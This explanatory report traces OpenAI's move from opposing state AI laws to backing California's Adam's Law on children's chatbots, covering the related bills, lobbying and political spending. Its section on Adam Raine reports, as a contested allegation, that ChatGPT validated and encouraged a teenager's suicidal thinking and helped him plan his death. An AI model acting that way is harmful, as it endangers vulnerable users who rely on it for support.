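# OpenAI's change of strategy on state AI laws and California's Adam's Law

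## The law, the death behind it and the report of a change at OpenAI

Adam's Law, or Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), is a California statute on chatbots that children use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The attorneys Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give all users the protections meant for minors. OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the bill and then urged Newsom to sign it. Four days after the signing, the Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, called this a "180-degree change" in the company's regulatory strategy, because a year earlier OpenAI had been trying to stop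 state AI laws.

Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI* (2026) shows Adam's mother, Maria Raine, holding a picture of her son at the signing event in Sausalito. Newsom signed 13 bills on children and the internet that day, at least one of them more disputed than Adam's Law. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) suggests the most disputed may have been a bill against "addictive" social media features for users under 16, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked Newsom to veto. Adam's Law had passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to its authors' press release, the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

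Given those margins, OpenAI's public endorsement at the end of August did not decide whether the bill passed. Governor Newsom's signature was less certain, because he had vetoed a chatbot bill by one of the same authors the year before. OpenAI addressed its letter of support to him.

California law calls these products companion chatbots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the term covers an AI system that gives human-like responses in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes customer service bots, internal productivity tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker sells it for, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT can be a companion chatbot even for a teenager who opened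 it to get help with homework. An operator is the person or company that makes such a chatbot available to users in California, which for ChatGPT is OpenAI.

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. A moratorium on state AI laws would be a blunt form of preemption, in which Congress would forbid states from making or enforcing such laws for a set number of years.

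### What Fortune reported, and on what evidence

Forlini contrasts OpenAI's approach to state AI laws in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Forlini writes, OpenAI argued that state-by-state regulation would cause confusion and burden AI companies with compliance work. Chris Lehane, who leads its policy work, wrote a long LinkedIn post that year about proposals for a federal moratorium. "We support the goal of a strong, national approach," Lehane wrote, adding that OpenAI would take direction from Congress on how to reach it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend without limit) that opposed state AI laws. In 2026, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked on the text of Adam's Law with its three authors, Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca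 Bauer-Kahan. After the legislature passed the bill, O'Leary wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "happy to support" it and expected it to set the standard for young people's safety with AI.

Fortune mistakenly gives Lehane the title that belongs to O'Leary. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as Axios (2025) correctly stated in an interview the year before. Konnath (2026) reported in *Jenner Atty And Ex-Newsom Aide O'Leary Heads To OpenAI* that O'Leary joined in January 2026, in a newly created post, and had earlier been Newsom's chief of staff. OpenAI therefore had someone in the talks who knew the governor's office from working there. But Forlini does not claim that the connection influenced the bill, and the legislature's near-unanimous votes were not due to the governor's former staff.

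The public posts are the strongest evidence, because OpenAI or its executives published them under their own names and anyone can compare them. For the talks themselves, Forlini relies on unnamed people "familiar with the negotiations". One of them described "moments of intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points were the most contentious. Forlini's account shows that OpenAI negotiated, but not what it asked for, won or gave up, or which side this source was on. Wicks did say on the record that the talks were long. "We negotiated for months with stakeholders to get this right," Wicks said in the authors' press release.

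OpenAI supplied much of the rest. A spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", and the company described its own part as educating policymakers about how the latest models work and how a chatbot differs from a social media feed. A bereaved family is suing OpenAI, so the company has good reason to describe its lobbying as education and to mention that its competitors took part. The description may still be accurate. Forlini also reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill's duties because it does not allow users under 18. That claim is more useful because anyone can check it against the text of the statute.

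This evidence does not fully support the phrase "180-degree change". The passage Forlini quotes from Lehane's 2025 post backed a national approach but did not say that states should pass no laws, and Forlini writes only that the post "strongly suggested" support for the moratorium. Brockman's donations were personal. OpenAI's 2026 statement of support introduces California's opportunity with the words "In the absence of federal action". A company that wanted a single national rulebook in both years could have written both texts. OpenAI's conduct did change, from resisting state bills to working on one and publicly backing it, but LinkedIn posts cannot establish whether its aim changed too.

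The new conduct also started before the signing of Adam's Law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's law on severe risks from the most capable AI models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had opposed that law's predecessor in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*; it then backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law before it was signed, when a veto was still possible. That is a real change from SB 53, but a smaller one than Fortune's phrase implies.

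### Adam Raine and the case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, the third of four siblings in an Orange County family, was a high-school student who played basketball, read avidly and was considering a career in medicine, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). The project and the law firm Edelson represent his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. The Raines allege that over several months ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death.

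Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the family's claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product without proof of carelessness. One allegation concerns the product's design more than any single reply. The family argues that OpenAI used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

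OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the answer OpenAI's lawyers filed in November 2025. They called the death a tragedy but wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for breaking its terms of use "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act."

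Both sides could be right about the facts they cite. A chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line a hundred times and still do harm in its other replies, and a court would need the whole record to weigh the two. OpenAI complains in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's lawyers quoted selected portions of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

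In defending the lawsuit, OpenAI asked for the mental health records of the extended Raine family, the family's communications with the media, and eulogies and guest lists from Adam's memorial service, according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Lehane. Edelson sees the requests as a threat to make the litigation "hell" for the parents. OpenAI told Transformer that Lehane has no part in its legal strategy in the case, and it says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it seeks only information relevant to the allegations in such suits.

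On February 3, 2026, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the suit with 11 other cases about ChatGPT and halted all 12 until a coordinating judge could take over. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side of the coordinated suits, which by then also named Microsoft. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in Focal News, a local outlet.

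The parents' account of what ChatGPT did therefore remains an allegation. In their press release, however, the bill's authors state as fact that Adam lost his life "after coaching by ChatGPT", whereas Forlini writes "allegedly".

Both sides of the lawsuit ended up endorsing the same statute. Adam's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in the bill authors' release, at about the time OpenAI was asking Newsom to sign it. A company can consistently accept rules for the future while contesting liability for the past, but the lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to support Adam's Law publicly that is unrelated to its views on state regulation. If OpenAI hoped for goodwill from other states, it got little. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against the company,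 and many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### The two chatbot bills of 2025

California's legislature had sent Governor Newsom two bills on companion chatbots in the autumn of 2025. He signed Padilla's SB 243 and vetoed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064.

SB 243 mostly requires warnings and procedures. An operator must have a protocol for keeping its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose this regardless, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation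 may sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* reported that some child safety groups objected to the word "knows", arguing that an operator could escape its duties toward minors by claiming not to know which users were minors.

AB 1064, by contrast, would have barred companies from making a companion chatbot available to minors if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges with a child. Newsom said he worried that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban on chatbot use by minors. The worry has some force, because a large language model can produce almost any kind of text, and its maker can make harmful replies rare much more easily than it can show that none are foreseeable. A cautious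 company might have shut minors out. Bauer-Kahan disagreed, and told Axios that the bill targeted the most harmful features and would have left educational tools alone. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, blamed its failure on lobbying by technology companies. A few months later the group joined OpenAI in backing a ballot measure on chatbots, which the two then dropped.

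In the veto message, Newsom promised to develop a bill in 2026 that would build on the framework of SB 243 and that "ensures young people can use AI" safely. Adam's Law is that bill, and its three authors each drew on a bill from 2025. Padilla brought SB 243. Wicks brought AB 1043, a law that provides for a signal of a user's age bracket. Operators must now use that signal, so they can less easily claim not to know a user's age. Bauer-Kahan brought the list of harmful behaviors from AB 1064. Adam's Law attaches a different duty to that list: a company may offer children a chatbot that could behave in these ways, but it is liable if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent the behavior.

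## What OpenAI argued about state AI laws before 2026

### The opposition to SB 1047

OpenAI's first big fight over a state AI law was over SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that covered the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that it would have made developers take "reasonable care" against harms such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million. They would also have had to build in a way to shut a model down and let outsiders test it. These duties would have applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting one.

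OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon mainly objected to a state regulating the chemical, biological and nuclear risks that the bill dealt with. He called these matters of national security and argued that the experts on them work for federal agencies. He said that states competing for the same few specialists would leave everyone with less expertise. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and repeated a congresswoman's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

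Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the warning about departures from California a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. He also complained that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His complaint was nearly right, since Kwon singled out the bill's safety protocols and its proposed Board of Frontier Models but objected to a state running them, not to their content.

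Kwon endorsed three bills in Congress: one to give the US AI Safety Institute legal backing, one to widen access to AI tools and one on AI education. As he described them, none would have imposed SB 1047's requirements on developers. Wiener said he would also support federal legislation, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. If California had waited for Congress, developers would have continued to work under the voluntary commitments that Kwon cited.

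Kwon wrote that "there is also a role for states to play" and gave deepfakes and bias in hiring as examples. A few lines later, however, he compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates, and concluded that AI "needs to be regulated in the same way". The two passages do not fit together well. The first is more specific and came with an offer to work with state lawmakers.

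According to Transformer, OpenAI also had registered lobbyists working on the bill and put plans to expand its San Francisco offices on hold while it pressed Newsom for a veto. Some of its staff signed an open letter in favor of SB 1047, which Kwon had told them they were free to do. Its competitor Anthropic instead proposed amendments. After Senator Scott Wiener adopted several of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs". Newsom vetoed the bill, and Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

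### The request to the White House and the moratorium

After the veto, OpenAI turned to the federal government. On March 13, 2025, Lehane (2025) sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI Action Plan, the first of which was preemption. He proposed that AI companies voluntarily share what they knew with the federal government and let it test their models, through a single "front door" at the Department of Commerce. In return, they would get easier access to government contracts, intelligence about threats, and relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

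The document is inconsistent about how much relief OpenAI wanted. Lehane first cited the 781 bills, which covered AI in general. In the detailed list further down, he proposed exempting participating companies only from state rules "that focus on frontier model security", such as SB 1047. That narrower request matches Kwon's letter. Leading with the larger number made the problem look worse than it was, since most bills in state legislatures never become law. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only an act of Congress could preempt state laws.

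The bigger change was in what would replace the state rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency and independent audits (Axios, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, 2025). The 2025 framework was optional, and Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that it would not set rules. Lehane justified this largely by pointing to China. He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they burden only the American side.

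The lawyer Oliver Roberts defended the request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). He warned that companies could face 50 different safety standards and 50 agencies to report to. He suggested, as one solution, preempting only state rules on training, testing and deploying frontier models, and letting states keep regulating uses such as job interviews. He admitted that the two categories might be hard to separate. A rule about what a companion chatbot may tell a child, for instance, regulates a use, but a company may have to retrain the underlying model to obey it.

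That spring Congress considered a much cruder idea, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In May, Altman said he was "not sure what a 10-year learning period means", but that one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great to him (Fortune, 2025). Lehane's LinkedIn post about the moratorium proposals that year was about as noncommittal. Neither man endorsed the ban in the remarks reporters quoted, and neither asked Congress to spare state laws on deepfakes or hiring, though Kwon had approved of such laws less than a year before.

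### The August 2025 letter to Newsom

The moratorium failed in the Senate that summer. By then, California was working on SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and it would protect whistleblowers, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. Lehane's letter to Newsom of August 11, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, does not mention SB 53 by number, but it proposed a rule that would have determined whom such a law could cover.

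Under the rule, California would consider a frontier developer "compliant with its state requirements" if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps AI companies show they are obeying the EU's AI Act, and CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so it would have met both conditions before California adopted the rule.

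Lehane's wording treated a developer as compliant if it signed a framework or entered an agreement. It did not require the company to keep its promises, or the promises to cover the same ground as the state law. If a developer had agreed to let CAISI test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, California would have had to treat that developer as meeting SB 53's duty to report safety incidents, even if the agreement did not mention incidents. SB 53 would have remained law, but the state would have had few large companies to enforce it against.

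Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on SB 53, made this objection publicly. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported his view that the provision could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, made the case at length. Harmonizing rules means aligning definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government can still enforce its own law. The blogger argued that Lehane was asking for substitution, in which a company that follows one set of rules no longer has to follow the other. The European code makes public disclosure optional, whereas SB 53 would require it. CAISI concentrates on national security, and its findings can stay classified. Several of the essay's quotations don't match the letter OpenAI published,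 so it is unreliable on Lehane's wording, but its distinction between harmonizing and substituting still applies to the published letter.

Lehane had a better argument about state capacity. Some safety tests need classified information that a state does not have, and even nomadsvagabonds conceded this. But SB 53 required companies to publish documents and report incidents, which a state agency can read without a security clearance. It did not require California to run such tests.

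He also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers and warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation". In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) blamed CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, for making housing much harder to build. The comparison does not suit SB 53, which had no project-by-project review. The request to exempt smaller developers soon became largely moot, because by the end of August legislators had raised the bill's threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million.

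Still, the letter moved away from OpenAI's position in March, when Lehane had asked Washington to shield companies from state laws. He now asked California to legislate in a form that others could copy, and offered to consider making OpenAI the first company to sign on to a "California Approach". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) presented the letter as a shift within a week, more than a year before Fortune reported a reversal. OpenAI emphasized continuity in its own post, writing that it had "consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines.

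### Trade groups and the fight over AB 1064

None of this correspondence concerned children. The 2025 fight over children's chatbots was about AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill to keep minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. Trade groups did most of the visible lobbying against it.

On September 19, 2025, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of five organizations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The groups argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover "effectively all chatbots", since most of them remember context and will discuss personal matters if a user brings them up. They expected companies to respond by imposing intrusive age checks or withholding products. They also argued that 16- and 17-year-olds have a constitutional right to receive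 information, and that letting private parties sue under the bill would encourage lawyers to interpret its text too broadly.

Some of these points were serious, and Newsom also raised the concern about breadth in his veto message, but the groups' cost estimate was not serious. They took forecasts that AI would raise economic output by 1 to 15 percent, applied those percentages to California's $266 billion in tax revenue, and warned of losses of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year. The state would lose that much only if a bill about children's companion chatbots wiped out nearly all of AI's economic benefit.

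Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, found in state disclosures that TechNet and another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, and CCIA reported $60,000. These sums cover all their lobbying of the legislature, so the share spent on AB 1064 is unknown. TechNet also spent roughly $10,000 on online advertisements against the bill. Several industry groups came to support Padilla's SB 243 as the alternative after amendments removed its third-party audits and other provisions. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243.

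It is less clear what part OpenAI itself played. Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet, which publicly commended Newsom for the veto, counts OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as members. Lima-Strong does not name OpenAI among those who lobbied on the bill. The most direct accusation is the headline of an October 2025 press release from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*. Less than 24 hours after the veto, Altman had announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT. But in the release, Bauer-Kahan attributes the successful lobbying to "the tech industry", and no instance is given of OpenAI contacting anyone about AB 1064.

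OpenAI and Anthropic are both linked to the campaign through their membership in TechNet, since members' dues help pay for a trade group's work. Membership does not show that OpenAI asked for the campaign or agreed with every argument in it.

### The subpoena to Encode

The complaint about OpenAI's conduct in the SB 53 debate is better documented. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk over the company's change from its nonprofit structure. Encode, which had three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

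Calvin went public on October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said the company had subpoenaed his private communications about the bill. He told Goldman that he had waited so the story would not distract from the bill's merits. He spoke out because Lehane had written on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53.

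Kwon replied for OpenAI that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation. He argued that Encode's support for Musk and incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions" about whether a competitor was behind Encode. Encode denied receiving money from Musk and refused to hand over documents. Kwon's question had some basis, because Encode had received funding from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk has given money in the past, as Transformer noted.

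But OpenAI did not obviously need a nonprofit's correspondence about a state bill to answer a question about funding, and accounts differ on how much it demanded. Goldman describes a request for all of Calvin's private communications on SB 53. Transformer describes a request for his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, which would fit Kwon's explanation much better. Either way, OpenAI's motive remains unproven. The subpoena also troubled people inside the company. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many ways to engage productively on something like SB 53.

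### Leading the Future

Two weeks after Lehane's letter to Newsom, Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political network, Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network launched with $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties in state and national races, and to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. One of its strategists, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News in April 2026 that it wanted candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI".

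Greg and Anna Brockman each gave the network's main committee $12.5 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Those four gifts account for $75 million of the $75.5 million the committee had raised by the end of March 2026. NOTUS reported that the network's own figure is higher, at $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, because it includes affiliated committees and nonprofits.

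Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law, and was running for Congress. Bores told Transformer that the network had announced its opposition so early "to try to scare anyone else from taking action". In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced the spending through federal records for The Intercept. According to a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores, who lost in June 2026.

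After that the network grew cautious. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still held $34 million in cash. Sledge also found that it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges violates disclosure rules. In November, the AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had together spent $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

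The large donations to Leading the Future came from the Brockmans, not from OpenAI, and when Transformer asked OpenAI about the network, the company referred the questions to the network. But Transformer also reported that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had input into the network's creation, that it was modeled on a crypto super PAC he had helped set up, and that he was said to give it "informal advice". Leading the Future is therefore fair evidence of what OpenAI's president was willing to fund and of a campaign that Lehane helped to start, but it doesn't establish the company's official position on any particular bill.

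Leading the Future and OpenAI were sometimes at odds. In December 2025, after New York's governor had rewritten the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, Lehane praised her for harmonizing the two laws, but the network kept campaigning against the legislator who had sponsored the act. On October 1, 2026, three weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law, Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the network another $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction."

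### No state laws, or matching ones

A complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws can support the claim that states should not regulate AI at all, or only that their rules should match. OpenAI did not make the first claim outright in any of these documents. It came closest in the spring of 2025, when Lehane asked for relief from 781 bills and Altman, responding to a question about a moratorium, welcomed a single federal approach. Kwon, in his 2024 letter, and Lehane, in the detailed part of his submission, argued more narrowly that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government.

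In August 2025, OpenAI argued that AI rules should match, but its proposal would have required very little of the company. Companies could have complied with California's law through commitments they had made elsewhere. By February 2026, OpenAI's argument had become more balanced. In *AI raises the stakes for national security*, Lehane (2026) still wanted one federal standard for the most powerful systems, but he now praised California and New York for helping to create a "de facto national standard" through their own laws. He left consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools to the states.

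A law on children's chatbots fits easily on the states' side of that line. Neither Kwon's letter nor Lehane's letter to Newsom discussed such laws, and Lehane's preemption proposal included them only in a broad count of 781 bills. OpenAI therefore had to reverse much less of its earlier position to endorse Adam's Law than it would have to endorse a state law on frontier safety. The endorsement contrasts most sharply with the campaign against AB 1064, though the documents show TechNet's involvement in that campaign and link OpenAI to it only as a TechNet member.

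## How OpenAI's strategy of matching state laws works

Lehane calls OpenAI's approach to the states "reverse federalism". Under his plan, OpenAI helps several large states pass nearly identical laws, expects companies to follow them across the country, and then asks Congress to adopt the result, whereas a company that wants one national rule usually asks Congress for it directly. He explained the plan in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), published on May 20. Two months later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) listed the duties he wanted states to copy.

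Both accounts are about frontier safety laws such as SB 53 and barely mention children's chatbots. In the July post, Lehane listed youth protection among the subjects on which states should keep serving as "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that implies trying different approaches rather than matching other states' laws. Adam's Law therefore came from a strategy that OpenAI had designed for frontier safety laws.

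### From large states to Congress

OpenAI started with states that were going to regulate anyway. Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois are "deep blue states" inclined toward regulation, so the only open question was what kind of rules they would pass. Lawmakers estimate that the three states also account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so it has little reason to limit its risk assessments to customers in the states that require them. A few state laws can therefore become a de facto national standard.

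In each state, Lehane pays particular attention to the governor. He told Politico that governors' offices are where "the proverbial buck stops", and that Newsom and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, worried about what an overly strict law would do to their states' AI economies. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that his decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder" and said that suggesting otherwise was a slap in the face to the people who had worked on California's laws. Lehane has reason to exaggerate his influence, while Newsom's office has reason to play it down. Lehane's account fits better with what happened in New York, where Hochul cut back a bill that the legislature had already passed.

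The next step is to agree on a few core duties. Lehane listed three in July: developers should publish a safety framework along with their risk assessments, report serious safety incidents, and submit to independent audits. He accepted that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warned that too many would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that drained money from safety work, especially at small companies. He also wanted states to stay out of national security and highly technical reviews of models. Kwon had made much the same argument in 2024 as a reason for California to reject SB 1047, while Lehane used it to limit what a state law should contain.

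Other states then copy the duties. Lehane told Politico that he had modeled this step on data privacy, where technology lobbyists secured near-identical laws in state after state while Congress failed to pass a federal one. But privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they kept people from suing over violations. Lehane answered that OpenAI is asking for relatively strong rules this time.

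Under this strategy, Congress acts after the states. Lehane argued in July that Congress would find it easier to establish a single set of national rules if it built on laws that large states had already passed. Until then, in his view, states could move the country toward a national standard by passing laws "that mirror one another".

### The template in California and New York

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was the template. It requires developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own or escaping human control. They must also describe how they protect their models from theft. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, if a loss of control or unauthorized access causes injury or damage, a company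 generally has 15 days to tell state regulators, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. The Next Web notes that California must also revisit the law every year, which gives companies and their critics a regular chance to propose changes.

Large developers could accept most of this without much trouble. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. A legal duty is still worth more than a voluntary promise, because a company can't quietly drop it when a competitor gets ahead.

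New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that an early version also required outside audits, which legislators removed because of industry opposition. Hochul's rewrite in December brought the act close to SB 53, but New York kept some features of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

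Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico that OpenAI had watered down the New York law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. He also said the company had worked consistently to weaken California's law, SB 53. On his account, matching state laws was a way to get weaker ones, because once California had a mild law, OpenAI could oppose anything stricter in New York as inconsistent. Lehane did little to rebut this in his July post, where he credited New York only with showing that a second jurisdiction could adopt the same approach.

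### The two Illinois bills

Illinois was the third large state on Lehane's list, and OpenAI first backed a bill there that would have protected developers from lawsuits. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, on February 4, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" caused by a frontier model if the developer met certain conditions. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

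Under the bill, a developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It could still qualify if it stopped following the protocol after release.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's code or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, much as Lehane had proposed to Newsom in August 2025. The Illinois version was somewhat stricter than what his letter proposed, because the federal agreement had to give the agency access to the models and let it release information about its evaluations. Another clause treated compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with the Illinois act, so a developer that already followed SB 53 could have argued that it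 had earned protection from liability without doing anything new. The act would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444 in April, and the bill's sponsor called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. Anthropic opposed it. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have made developers publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have held them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

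Legal scholars told Munis that SB 3444 required too little in return for its protection. Anat Lior, an assistant professor at Drexel University, explained that courts typically do not consider a company's state of mind when it does something highly dangerous. Under SB 3444, an injured person would have had to show that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, a much harder case to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI considered the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

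On May 12, OpenAI changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony for the company. A safe harbor is a rule that protects those who meet its conditions, in this case from liability. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach among the states. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

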